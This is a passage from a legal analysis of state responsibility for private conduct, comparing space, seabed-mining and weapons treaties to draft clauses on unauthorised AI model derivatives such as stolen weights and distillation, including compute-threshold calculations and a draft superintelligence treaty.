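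The special rule and the general rules combine here much as Article 55 allows. Under the Convention's liability clause, a sponsoring state must pay only if there is damage. Customary law has no such requirement, and the Chamber held that it still governs a sponsoring state's failure that causes no material damage. The Convention limits when the state must pay but does not make the failure lawful.

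The Chamber's summary of the general law of attribution is less careful. It mentions companies with governmental powers and conduct that a state adopts, but leaves out conduct carried out on a state's instructions. The judges were probably being brief, since it is hard to believe they meant to let a sponsoring state order a violation and then rely on its legislation.

#### When the company cannot pay

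Suppose a mining company causes $500 million of damage and has only $50 million. The victims can claim the other $450 million from the state that sponsored the company only if the state's negligence contributed to the damage. If the state's laws and supervision were adequate, or if it was negligent but that made no difference to the accident, it owes nothing and the victims lose the $450 million.

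Some states had argued that sponsors should have a *residual liability* to cover whatever the company could not. The Chamber held that neither the Convention nor customary law provided for this. It suggested that the Authority consider a trust fund. The Authority's draft mining regulations include a compensation fund, but *The plume carries no flag* (Mathlouthi, 2026) notes that the regulations remain unadopted.

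This outcome is hard on the victims, who had no say in the sponsorship, while the sponsor may have collected fees from it. Residual liability would have given sponsors a strong reason to choose solvent companies. It would probably also have kept small countries like Nauru out of seabed mining, although the Convention is meant to help developing countries take part. A sponsor can reduce the gap by demanding insurance or proof of funds, and the Chamber listed a company's financial viability among the subjects a sponsor's law might cover.

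#### NORI and the American route

NORI is now at the centre of the first contested case before the Chamber. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) traces the dispute to April 2025, when the American president issued an executive order directing federal agencies to facilitate seabed mining under American law, including in areas beyond national jurisdiction. The United States is not a party to the Convention. The Metals Company, NORI's Canadian parent, soon announced that it would pursue commercial mining through an American subsidiary. The Metals Company also owns Tonga Offshore Mining, which Tonga sponsors.

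The Authority's council ordered an inquiry into whether its contractors were meeting their obligations. NORI sued the Authority in June 2026. According to Terra Daily's *Deep-sea mining firm TMC sues international regulator*, the company alleged a breach of due process and wanted to stop the Authority from cancelling its exploration contract, which was due for renewal in July. Tonga Offshore Mining brought a parallel case.

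On 18 July the Seabed Disputes Chamber ordered the International Seabed Authority to follow due process in both the inquiry and the renewal (ITLOS, *Nauru Ocean Resources Inc v International Seabed Authority*, 2026). It did not suspend the inquiry (Hong, *Before Exploitation Begins*, 2026). The Authority's *Statement on the Orders Delivered by the Seabed Disputes Chamber* stresses that the orders do not prejudge the merits. The Authority's council extended the disputed exploration contract later that month, according to Eco-Business's *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*.

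So far, the case is about how the Authority treats its contractors. Nobody has established that NORI broke its obligations, let alone that Nauru failed to supervise it. The campaign group Greenpeace argues that a sponsorship agreement revised in May 2025 shows NORI preparing to accommodate unlawful mining. If the inquiry reached the same conclusion, Nauru would have to explain what it had done to ensure that NORI complied.

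Nauru's duty may not cover the mining itself. The parent company plans to mine under a US licence through its American subsidiary, which Nauru does not sponsor. The United States never accepted the Convention, but Mathlouthi argues that this arrangement concentrates responsibility on it, because customary duties to prevent pollution and assess environmental effects still bind it. That seems right for pollution, where custom is well established. But if a company moved its AI work to a state outside an AI treaty, custom would be a much weaker substitute for the treaty, because the customary duty on derivatives is so uncertain.

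### Duties to prohibit conduct by law

#### Chemical weapons

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to "prohibit natural and legal persons anywhere on its territory", including companies, from doing what the Convention forbids to states. Each party must pass criminal laws for this purpose and extend them to its nationals abroad. Article VI uses the same word as the rules on seabed mining, requiring measures to "ensure" that people use toxic chemicals only for permitted purposes.

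Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention report their laws to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose inspectors also visit chemical plants. In 2003 so many parties still lacked laws the convention requires that the organisation adopted an action plan, which relied mostly on legal help, deadlines and reporting. A party that lacks these laws is in breach even if nobody is poisoned, but governments have generally treated this as a problem to fix and not as a reason to claim reparation.

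The best-known prosecution under such a law is that of Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania who repeatedly spread toxic chemicals on a friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob after learning that her husband had fathered the friend's child. The friend suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Local police took no action, but federal prosecutors charged Bond under the statute that implements the Convention. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that Congress had not clearly indicated that the statute covered local assaults of this kind, and left such cases to state law.

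The ruling did not obviously put the United States in breach, because Article VII requires a state to prohibit the conduct but does not prescribe which statute or level of government must do so. The ruling does show how a court can make an implementing law narrower than its text suggests, years after the government has reported the law as complete.

#### Biological weapons

Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention requires each party to take any necessary measures to "prohibit and prevent" the development, production, acquisition or retention of biological weapons within its territory or under its jurisdiction or control. At review conferences, the parties have called for criminal laws and better laboratory security. The convention has no inspectorate, so in practice each government assesses its own compliance.

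In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a microbiologist in Ohio, ordered plague bacteria by post from an American supplier, using the letterhead of a laboratory that did not exist. The United States had outlawed biological weapons in 1990, but possessing the bacteria was legal unless prosecutors could prove that Harris wanted them as a weapon. They charged him with fraud for the false order instead. In 1996 Congress tightened the rules on transfers of dangerous germs. Harris's case resembles Variant 2, in which F's false accounts may be easier to punish than what F does with the answers.

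The word "prevent" could make Article IV much stricter than a duty to legislate. Under Article 14 of the ILC Articles, a state breaches an obligation to prevent an event when the event occurs (Centre for International Law, *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, 2001). This rule fixes only the time of the breach and leaves open whether the state promised success or only proper efforts. A complainant who argued that any private biological weapon proves a breach would therefore need more than Article 14 to support the claim.

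State practice suggests that Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention requires states to try to prevent private work on biological weapons, not to guarantee that they succeed. In 1993 members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo. Nobody was harmed, apparently because they had used a vaccine strain. Japan had passed a law against biological weapons in 1982, and no government seems to have accused it of breaching Article IV when the cult's programme came to light.

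#### Resolution 1540

In April 2004, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 extended these duties to every member state, including those that had not joined the treaties. It requires states to "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" that prohibit non-state actors from making, possessing, transferring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also control related materials, including their export. The resolution defines a non-state actor as a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State", so the term can cover companies.

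A nuclear smuggling case had shown why such a duty might be useful. In 2003 investigators intercepted centrifuge parts bound for Libya and traced them to a factory in Malaysia, which had made them for the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. The company said it had thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry, and the Malaysian police found that it had broken no law. After Resolution 1540 was adopted in 2004, a state that left such a gap in its laws breached an international obligation. Malaysia passed its Strategic Trade Act in 2010.

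A Security Council committee collects reports on what states have done and helps to arrange assistance. It does not decide whether a state is responsible for a company's shipment. National courts do most of the enforcement, against the companies. In 2019, for example, a court in Antwerp convicted three Belgian firms of shipping chemicals to Syria without the required licences. The chemicals included isopropanol, a common solvent that can also be used to make sarin. The shipments continued from 2014 to 2016, which suggests weak customs checks, but Belgium had a licensing law and eventually enforced it.

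### Firm F under each type of clause

Suppose States A and B have a treaty that forbids making a derivative of a controlled model without the origin state's permission, whether from stolen weights, distilled answers or leaked files. State B has passed a good law that requires developers to register new models and declare how they trained them, lets inspectors examine their records, and makes it a crime to create an unauthorised derivative.

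F lies on its registration form and keeps a second set of records, and the inspectors who visit find nothing. When State A later supplies evidence, State B promptly prosecutes F and shuts down the derivative. By then State A's developer has lost $300 million, and F has $20 million left. The table compares this outcome with what would have happened if State B had passed no law.

| Model for the AI clause | What State A must prove | Good law, which F evaded | No law |
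|---|---|---|---|
| Space treaty, on Cheng's reading | F's activity belongs to State B and broke the treaty | State B is responsible | State B is responsible |
| Seabed mining | State B made too little effort; for compensation, also that this caused damage | State B is not responsible | State B is in breach, and pays if a law would have averted the loss |
| Weapons treaties and Resolution 1540 | State B's law is missing, defective or unenforced | State B is not responsible | State B is in breach, even before F begins |

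Under a clause like the space treaty's, State B's careful inspections do not protect it from liability. Once State A proves what F did, it can claim the $280 million that F cannot pay. State B would argue for the narrower reading, under which its law and inspections would be a defence, and there would be no court ruling on Article VI to settle the argument.

Under a seabed-style clause, State A must find a weakness in the supervision, such as inspectors who accepted F's declaration without testing a model or ignored an earlier warning about F. State A must then show that better inspectors would have stopped F in time. This is easier in Variant 1, where the stolen weights are on F's own machines, than in Variant 2, where F may have sent its queries through a foreign reseller and kept only a text file. If State A cannot show this, the developer bears the $280 million loss, just as victims of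 an insolvent mining company would bear theirs.

A clause that only requires legislation gives State A no claim on these facts. State A would have a claim if State B's statute covered stolen weights but not distillation, or if prosecutors never used the statute. It could bring that claim without proving any loss, but recovering the $280 million would be harder because it would still have to trace the loss to the defect in the law.

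The clause that makes State B pay whenever F makes a derivative looks best for State A, but it may make F harder to catch, because any evidence State B's inspectors find against F is also evidence against State B. Under the seabed rule, finding and punishing F is part of State B's defence. State A therefore gets less money under that rule, but it can more reasonably expect State B to help find out what F did.

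## How an AI agreement could word the duty over derivatives

No treaty written for AI yet obliges a state to stop its companies from copying another country's model. Negotiators who want such a duty would have to draft it themselves, because the two texts they could borrow from have no clause on copied models. One is a human rights treaty that already covers private AI developers, and the other is a proposed agreement to halt work on superintelligence.

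### The Framework Convention on AI

In September 2024 the Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature. Article 3 requires a state to apply the whole convention to companies that act on behalf of public authorities, but for all other companies the state must only "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Stoyanova links this treatment of private actors to the treaty's origins in the Council of Europe.

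Each state declares how it will meet the weaker duty. The European Union promises to apply the convention's main obligations to private actors through its AI Act, while Ukraine promises only "other appropriate measures" (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, in the Dutch government's treaty database). In its explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) says that the duty is binding but that states can meet it with voluntary measures. State B might therefore comply by promoting an industry code that Firm F never signs.

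The convention would not help State A much in any case. Its drafters counted fine-tuning among the activities it covers, but only where those activities could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Copying a company's weights mainly harms the company's business. If F's derivative screened job applicants by race, State B would have to address the discrimination, but it would owe the same duty if F had built the model from scratch. The convention also excludes national defence, lets states exempt activities that protect their national security, and generally leaves out research on systems not yet available for use.

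The convention was also not in force by mid-October 2026. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories in June, but the Dutch database recorded only one ratification, the European Union's. The convention needs four more to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe members. The United States has signed it, but China has not. If such a mild duty attracts so few ratifications in two years, governments are unlikely to accept a stricter one quickly.

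### "Prevent" and "not permit" in the superintelligence draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, has long warned that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a paper by four of its researchers, contains a complete draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The researchers acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

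The draft measures training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. It bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs need no approval. For models that already existed when the agreement took effect, the ban on further training starts at 10^23 operations.

Under Article I, each party "prohibits and prevents" the development of superintelligence within its borders and jurisdiction. Under Article IV, each party agrees "to not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to exceed the training limits. If F secretly ran a forbidden training job in State B, State A would argue that these are obligations of result, so State B broke them as soon as F crossed the limit. State B would argue that they are obligations of conduct and cite its inspections as evidence that it met them.

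State A could point to Article V, which calls for "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of AI chips. The drafters evidently knew how to ask for effort alone, and they left those words out of Articles I and IV. Their commentary adds that nobody, anywhere, can be allowed to build superintelligence even once. A tribunal reading the treaty in light of its purpose would give that statement weight.

More precedent supports State B. International courts have read a duty to "prevent" genocide and a duty to "ensure" that seabed miners obey the rules as duties to make proper efforts. "Permit" also suggests that a government knew of the conduct or at least tolerated it, and a government that F deceived has hardly permitted it. Article IV also requires a party that discovers a forbidden run to halt and report it. If every such run were already a breach, a party would be admitting a breach each time it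 reported a run.

A tribunal would probably treat the duty over derivatives as an obligation of conduct, with a very demanding standard because the feared harm is so great. Drafters should settle the question themselves with one sentence saying whether a party is responsible for a violation that it could not reasonably have prevented.

### Disputes, strikes and the inspectors' copies

Scher and colleagues do not specifically address stolen weights or distillation. Article VIII restricts research that would dramatically cut the computing power needed to develop highly capable general-purpose systems, which might cover some new distillation methods. Monitored runs may use only techniques on an approved list, so the coalition could leave distillation off it. Both rules would also apply to a developer that distilled its own model, as many do to make smaller and cheaper versions.

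The draft could create a new way for weights to reach a rival. Its technical body may request copies of any model whose training it monitors, including the finished one. Article X requires the body to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. But under Article XIII, parties will not gain access to models they did not train unless the owner grants it. The drafters presumably meant Article XIII to prevail, but they did not say so, and both governments would have a motive to read Article X broadly.

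If State A complained about F, State B would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to clarify the facts. The dispute could then go to an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, which could call for sanctions or require a party to give up AI hardware. The council decides by consensus, and the draft does not exclude the accused government from the vote, so an American complaint about a Chinese company would probably fail unless China agreed with it.

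Article XII permits "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware. As a last resort, a party may take them against a "State or other actor", so it could destroy a data centre on State B's territory even if State B had broken no obligation. The draft also presumes that unauthorised AI development that violates Article IV's limits aims at superintelligence.

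Negotiators should therefore give the rule on derivatives its own article and remedies rather than add it to Article IV. If it were in Article IV, an unlicensed copy of a customer-service chatbot could count as an attempt to build superintelligence, and State A would have an argument for bombing the company that made it.

### Why a compute limit misses derivatives

Developers estimate the computation needed for training as C ≈ 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights.

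Suppose F trains a student with 70 billion weights on the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February 2026. Anthropic did not publish their length, so assume 1,000 tokens each, or 16 billion tokens in all. One pass through the data takes

6 × 70 billion × 16 billion ≈ 6.7 × 10^21 operations.

This is about two-thirds of the draft's monitoring threshold, so F would not have to tell anyone. The 16 million exchanges were also the combined total for three companies. The table applies the same assumptions to each company's share, and to the 10,000 answers in the *DistillGuard* experiments. The times are for 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, which the draft estimates would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations.

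| Training data | Operations | Share of the 10^22 threshold | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DistillGuard*, 10,000 answers | 4.2 × 10^18 | 0.04% | 4 minutes |
| DeepSeek, 150,000 exchanges | 6.3 × 10^19 | 0.6% | 1 hour |
| Moonshot, 3.4 million exchanges | 1.4 × 10^21 | 14% | 1 day |
| MiniMax, 13 million exchanges | 5.5 × 10^21 | 55% | 4 days |
| All three companies, 16 million exchanges | 6.7 × 10^21 | 67% | 5 days |

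The hardware used to make a derivative could also go unmonitored. The draft requires monitoring only for clusters larger than 16 H100s, a set that cost about $500,000 in 2025. Training all the weights of a 70-billion-weight model typically takes around 1,120 gigabytes of memory, which just fits in the 1,280 gigabytes that 16 H100s have, and training with LoRA takes much less.

These results depend on the assumed length of the exchanges. The largest run would cross the monitoring threshold if the exchanges averaged more than about 1,500 tokens, and long coding sessions can easily be longer than that. It would also cross the threshold if F made two passes through the data. But F could stay under the threshold by choosing a smaller student or by splitting the work into several runs, since the draft's definition of a training run leaves open whether successive runs on one model add up.

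The calculation also leaves out the compute used for the student's original training. Training a 70-billion-weight model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 operations, which the draft would forbid. F avoids this limit if it starts from an open model trained before the agreement. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 existing models above their main limit, many with openly released weights, and accept that nobody can stop people from using them.

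Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem. To catch a run like *DistillGuard*'s, inspectors would need to know about any job that a single H100 can finish in a little over an hour, which would mean supervising almost every university laboratory and start-up that works on AI.

The compute limit can still serve its own purpose. Its drafters want to stop models from becoming far more capable, and a student model is usually weaker than its teacher. But Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out that AI would keep improving under a compute cap because of better algorithms and training data. A strong model's answers are one source of better data. A rule on derivatives therefore has to be based on where a model came from, however much compute its training used.

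Other proposals share this gap. A 2025 paper by Rebecca Scholefield and colleagues, which Finke lists among proposals to limit frontier AI, suggests a treaty with strict oversight above a compute threshold. It would also require audits of developers' information security. The audits could make weights harder to steal, but they would place the duty on State A's side and do little about a customer who queries the model.

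### Three possible wordings

Here are three ways to write the main obligation.

1. "Each Party is responsible for any unauthorised derivative that an entity within its jurisdiction makes, as if the Party had made it."
2. "Each Party shall take all reasonable measures to prevent entities within its jurisdiction from making or distributing unauthorised derivatives."
3. "Each Party shall make it an offence to make or distribute an unauthorised derivative, and shall investigate any substantiated complaint within 60 days."

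| Wording | What State A must prove | Likely reaction of governments | State B's reason to look away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict responsibility | F made the derivative | Most would refuse | Strong, because finding F's derivative creates a debt |
| Duty to prevent | State B's precautions were inadequate | Some would accept it for dangerous models | Moderate, if the duty starts only when State B knows |
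| Duty to legislate and investigate | State B has no adequate law, or did not properly investigate | Easiest to accept | Weak, though it may investigate half-heartedly |

A strict-responsibility clause, such as one modelled on the space treaty, discourages State B from exposing F. Suppose State B discovers that F's derivative has caused $280 million of damage that F cannot pay, and estimates a 20 per cent chance that State A will prove the case without help. State B can then expect to pay $56 million (20 per cent of $280 million) if it stays silent, but the full $280 million if it reports F.

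Drafters could offer a discount to states that report promptly. If such a state owes only 10 per cent of the debt, State B pays $28 million and does better by reporting. Reporting is cheaper only if the share a state still owes is smaller than its chance of getting caught. For distillation that chance may be very low, because F can conceal its role by using a foreign reseller. If it is 2 per cent, the discount has to remove more than 98 per cent of the debt, which would leave little of strict responsibility. A penalty for concealment would help, but State A would then have to prove what State B's officials knew.

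Governments with many AI companies would also dislike the first wording. It would make the United States, for example, answerable for every American start-up that distilled a Chinese model, and China's commerce ministry already says many American companies do this.

A duty to prevent is fairer to a careful government but requires more administrative capacity than most countries have. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the European Union and 19 other jurisdictions that host no leading AI developer. Only 22 per cent of the provisions in the study were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions imposed a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models, and almost all the bodies that evaluate AI had no power to act on their findings. These jurisdictions matter because making a derivative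 takes so little computing power that F could do it in any of them.

The third wording is the best starting point. Even the countries in that study could pass a criminal law and give an existing agency the power to demand records. State A could check fairly easily whether they had done so. The main risk is a token investigation, in which an official calls F, accepts its denial and closes the file. The clause should therefore list the steps an investigation must include, ending with a reasoned reply to State A. If State B misses the deadline without a good excuse, a tribunal could presume it has breached the duty.

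This would leave State A's developer without compensation from State B in many cases. The treaty could give the developer a right to sue F in State B's courts, though that is worth little if F has no money. Negotiators could add the second wording for stolen weights of a short list of especially dangerous models, because a state can reasonably be expected to take more care with a model that helps people make biological weapons. Applying that duty to every commercial chatbot would use up inspectors' time on cases that are mostly disputes between competitors.

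### What counts as a derivative

Fine-tuned and merged models are fairly easy to define, because F must have started from a copy of the controlled model's weights. Distilled models are harder to define. If a derivative is any model "trained on the outputs" of another, almost every new language model qualifies, because the internet is full of chatbot output. Some models trained on such text even generate replies that identify them as ChatGPT.

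A definition based on similarity could include models that were developed independently and miss models that were copied. Two developers who use similar data and methods can independently produce models that behave alike, and a developer who distills a controlled model can disguise the resulting student model by training it to write in a different style. Similarity is useful evidence of copying, but the agreement should not define derivatives by it.

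A percentage threshold would be a poor way to decide which derivatives the duty covers. American export controls generally reach a foreign-made product only if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value, usually 25 per cent, but nobody can say what percentage of a student model's ability came from its teacher. Computing power can be measured, and the EU uses it as a test. A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally takes on a provider's duties there only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. Most makers of derivatives use less than that, so the same test would exempt them.

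A workable definition would depend on how F got the answers and what it did with them. It could cover a model whose developer deliberately collected a controlled model's outputs for training, and knew or should have known that the provider had forbidden this. It would then not cover a developer that scraped the public web, or a company that fine-tuned F's derivative in good faith, at least until someone told the company where the derivative came from.

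The clause must also specify who decides which models are controlled. If State A could add any model to its national list, it could expand State B's obligations by passing a regulation, and few governments would agree to that. A list agreed by the parties and annexed to the agreement would be slower to update but much easier for governments to accept. Negotiators could speed up the updates by letting each party nominate models and giving the others 30 days to object.

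### Leaked and open weights

Companies that release their own weights openly should not be able to rely on the clause. Anysphere's fine-tuning of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, for example, would not involve a controlled model. If a firm broke the terms of Moonshot's open licence, Moonshot could sue, but there is little reason to hold a government responsible for the breach.

Leaks are a harder case because the developer never agreed to the release. In March 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online, about a week after Meta started sharing them with approved researchers. Hobbyists were soon fine-tuning their own copies, and that July Meta released the model's successor openly. If a treaty had required states to stop everyone from making derivatives of LLaMA, they would have spent those months pursuing hobbyists for using a model similar to the one Meta was about to release.

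Forbidding companies from selling or publicly hosting derivatives of leaked models makes more sense than forbidding everyone from possessing them, because State B can find and shut down a commercial service but cannot search every laptop. The agreement could also require the origin state to renew its claim every year, so that the duty lapses once the weights are too widespread or outdated to matter.

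Negligence on State A's side should also count. Under Article 39 of the ILC Articles, reparation takes account of negligence that contributed to the injury, whether by the injured state or by the person or company on whose behalf it claims. If the developer left its weights on an unprotected server, State A should recover less from State B. A treaty could set minimum security standards so that the two governments need not argue later about what was negligent.

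### Models made before the agreement

Suppose the agreement takes effect on 1 January 2028 and F finished its derivative in November 2027. Under Article 13 of the ILC Articles, no state could have breached the agreement that November, because it was not yet in force. States may agree to pay compensation for earlier conduct, but they would have to say so clearly.

The choice of verb matters because Article 14 distinguishes a completed act, even one whose effects last, from a continuing one. Making a derivative ends when training ends, so a rule against *making* derivatives would not cover F's model. *Hosting* or *selling* one continues for as long as F does it, so a rule against those activities would apply from 1 January. The European Court of Human Rights reasoned similarly about land that the Greek navy had occupied since 1967, long before people in Greece could bring claims to the court.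 It treated the occupation as a continuing violation and ruled against Greece.

Under Article 14, a State breaches a duty to prevent an event when the event occurs, and the breach lasts as long as the event continues. If the clause required State B to prevent the distribution of derivatives, and F's model was already on sale on 1 January, State A could argue that State B was in breach from the first day. If the clause required only reasonable efforts, State B would have a good defence, since it had not yet had time to make any, but a strict clause would not allow that defence.

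Distillation creates another loophole. F could collect millions of answers in 2027 and train on them in 2029. If the clause forbade only unauthorised querying, F would have finished the forbidden part before the agreement began. The clause should therefore also cover training on answers that a company collected earlier. This would not be retroactive, because the training would take place after the agreement took effect.

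Scher and colleagues would let old models remain in use but limit how much anyone may train them further. Negotiators could treat old derivatives similarly. Companies would have 120 days, the period the draft allows for registering chips, to declare any derivative they already had. They could keep using a declared model but could not train it further or release its weights without permission. State A would accept some past copying in exchange for a list of the models involved, which it would otherwise struggle to obtain. Companies might hesitate to declare anything that exposed them to prosecution, so the treaty would also have to protect them from charges based on their own declarations.

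## Several states, and what each must answer for

AI companies rarely do all their work in one country. Suppose Firm F is a State B company, but it trains its derivative in a data centre in State C and accesses State A's model through a reseller in State D. The governments of B, C and D can each argue that the important part happened elsewhere.

The arrangement is realistic, since the Chinese firms that Anthropic accused in February 2026 reached Claude through proxy services. Foreign data centres have also become part of the dispute. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports suspicions that Megaspeed International, a Singapore data-centre company, sold Chinese companies remote access to American AI chips.

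### Jurisdiction over each part of the work

A state has jurisdiction over what happens on its territory and, in most respects, over what its nationals do abroad. A company normally has the nationality of the state under whose law it was formed and where it has its registered office, as the International Court of Justice held in *Barcelona Traction* (1970). State B can therefore regulate F even when F works in State C.

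Enforcing them is harder. State B's police cannot enter the data centre in State C and seize the machines unless State C agrees, but they can order F's directors to stop the training and hand over the records, wherever F keeps them. American law already works this way for cloud companies, which must produce data they control under the CLOUD Act of 2018, even if the data is on a server abroad.

| Part of the work | State best placed to act | What it can do | What it may not know |
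|---|---|---|---|
| F's decisions, staff and records | B | Question directors, demand records, order F to stop | What F runs on foreign servers |
| Training | C | Make the data centre identify its customer, keep logs and cut off access | Where the training data came from |
| Accounts and queries | D | Investigate false identities and shut down the reseller | What F does with the answers |
| The model's interface | A | Require or help the developer to check its customers | Who is behind an account |

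The customary duty to prevent harm grew out of a state's control of its territory. If the duty covers derivatives at all, State C would therefore owe it for the data centre and State D for the reseller. It is less clear that State B must also control what F does in State C. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011) hold that human rights law generally neither requires nor forbids states to regulate their companies' activities abroad.

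A treaty could settle the point. The draft agreement on superintelligence refers to "any entity within its jurisdiction", which arguably places F under the jurisdiction of both State B, whose nationality it holds, and State C, where the machines are. Both states would then have to stop a forbidden training run, though each might leave the inspection to the other.

In Variant 1, State C's task is fairly simple if State A supplies a digital fingerprint of the stolen weights, because the data centre can search for a matching file, though F could defeat the search by encrypting the file. In Variant 2, State C's inspectors might find only a large file of questions and answers. State D could learn more from the reseller's account records, but a reseller that mixes F's queries with those of other customers may not know what F is using the answers for.

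State A must also show that it is entitled to bring the claim. Under Article 44 of the ILC Articles, a claim must satisfy the rules on nationality. OpenAI and Anthropic serve many European customers through Irish companies, and if an Irish company suffered the loss, Ireland would be the natural claimant. Where the rule on local remedies applies, the injured company must first try any effective remedy in the courts of the accused state, which could mean three lawsuits if three states are accused. State A can avoid this step if it complains of a wrong to itself, such as a violation of its sovereignty.

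### Derivatives of derivatives

Suppose F releases its derivative openly. Firm G, in another country, fine-tunes it. Firm H, in a third country, merges G's model with two others and sells the result. Someone then uses the merged model to damage a water plant in State A.

F knew where its training data came from, but G may have had no reason to ask, and H may never have heard of State A's model. Each firm also added its own work, which makes it harder to trace the ability that did the damage to State A. No single government has power over all three firms.

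Each further step also adds uncertainty. State A may have firm proof that F copied its model, but it must still show that G started from F's model, that H started from G's, and that the harmful ability was passed down. If a tribunal is 80 per cent sure of each of the three points, and they are independent, it can be only about 51 per cent sure of all three (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

In any case, tribunals do not compensate every loss that follows from a wrongful act. In *Trail Smelter*, the United States also sought compensation for businesses that had lost trade because the fumes had made local farmers poorer. The tribunal refused, calling this damage "too indirect, remote and uncertain". State B would make the same argument about H's customers.

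American policy has a similar weakness. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* cites research arguing that Chinese laboratories pick up extracted capabilities from one another through published techniques and openly released weights. Sanctions on the laboratory that queried Claude would have little effect on another laboratory that had learned from the first one's published model.

### Aid to another state

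Article 16, in the text published by the Centre for International Law, makes a state responsible if it "aids or assists another State" in an internationally wrongful act. The assisting state must know the circumstances of the act, and the act must be one that would also be wrongful if the assisting state committed it. The International Court of Justice accepted in 2007 that this rule is part of customary international law.

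Suppose States A and B have a treaty against unauthorised derivatives, and State B breaks it by ordering F to make one. State C's government lends F a state-owned data centre. State C is responsible for assisting only if it knew what F would use the data centre for, though it need not have known that the work was unlawful. The International Law Commission's commentary adds that the helper must have meant to facilitate the act. Lawyers dispute this requirement because the text of Article 16 mentions only knowledge.

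State C has a better defence if it never joined the treaty. It would not have acted wrongfully by making the derivative itself, so it is not responsible under Article 16 even if it knew all the facts. A state outside an AI agreement could therefore help a member to break it, and be paid to do so. If the data centre were private, State C would have a further defence, because the help would not be State C's own act.

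Governments accused of complicity often argue that the act they allegedly assisted was lawful. After American aircraft bombed Libya in April 1986, some of them flying from British bases, Libya accused Britain of sharing responsibility. Britain replied that the raid was lawful self-defence. State C could make a similar argument, because there is little agreement on whether copying a model violates international law.

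Article 16 covers only aid to another state, so it does not apply if F acted on its own initiative. A government that lends processors to State B's ministry may therefore share responsibility, but one that lends them to F does not, even if it does so knowingly.

That difference is hard to defend on policy grounds, and states have removed it where they cared enough. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention promise never to assist "anyone" in conduct it prohibits, which includes companies. Resolution 1540 similarly bars states from supporting non-state actors who seek weapons of mass destruction. Negotiators of an AI agreement could remove the difference by using the word "anyone".

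### When more than one state is responsible

Under Article 47, if several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, the injured state may hold any of them responsible. It cannot recover more than its total loss, and a state that pays may seek a contribution from the others.

Nauru benefited from this approach. Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom had jointly administered the island while phosphate mining stripped much of its land. Nauru sued only Australia, which objected that the other two governments should have been in court too. The International Court of Justice let the case go ahead in 1992. Australia settled the following year for 107 million Australian dollars, and the United Kingdom and New Zealand each paid Australia 12 million towards the cost.

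If States B and C jointly ran the laboratory that copied State A's model, State A could claim its whole loss from whichever was easier to sue. But if B, C and D had each failed to supervise a company on their own territory, they would have committed three separate wrongs. State A would have to prove what each government knew, what it could have done, and what difference that would have made.

A court may also be unable to hear a case against only the state that helped. In *East Timor* (1995), Portugal challenged a treaty that Australia had made with Indonesia over the seabed off East Timor. The International Court of Justice declined to decide, because it would first have had to rule on whether Indonesia had acted lawfully, and Indonesia had not accepted its jurisdiction. A claim that State C aided State B would face the same obstacle, since it depends on a finding that State B broke the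 law, but a claim that State C failed in its own duty to supervise the data centre might not.

### Compensation for copying, and for failing to prevent it

Article 31 requires a responsible state to make full reparation for the injury "caused by" its wrongful act, so the wrong that State A proves limits what it can recover. If State B ordered the copying, a tribunal asks what position State A's developer would be in if F had never copied the model. If State B failed to exercise due diligence, the tribunal asks what position the developer would be in if State B had made a proper effort.

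A state that only failed to prevent harm must sometimes compensate for all of it. In *Corfu Channel*, Albania had to pay £843,947 for the damaged destroyers and the dead and injured sailors, though the Court found only that Albania had failed to warn of the mines. A warning would have kept the ships away, so the whole loss followed from the failure to warn.

In the Genocide case, by contrast, the Court awarded Bosnia no money for Serbia's failure to prevent the massacre. Bosnia had not shown with sufficient certainty that Serbia's influence would have been enough to avert it, so the Court held that the appropriate remedy was a declaration that Serbia had breached its duty.

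In 2022 the Court applied a rule more favorable to the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Uganda had occupied the Congolese district of Ituri and failed to stop other armed groups from killing and looting there. The Court held that Uganda had to prove that this failure did not cause a given injury in Ituri. State A would like to use that rule against State B, but Uganda had its army in the district as an occupying power. A government that regulates a software company has much less control, so a tribunal would probably follow the Genocide case.

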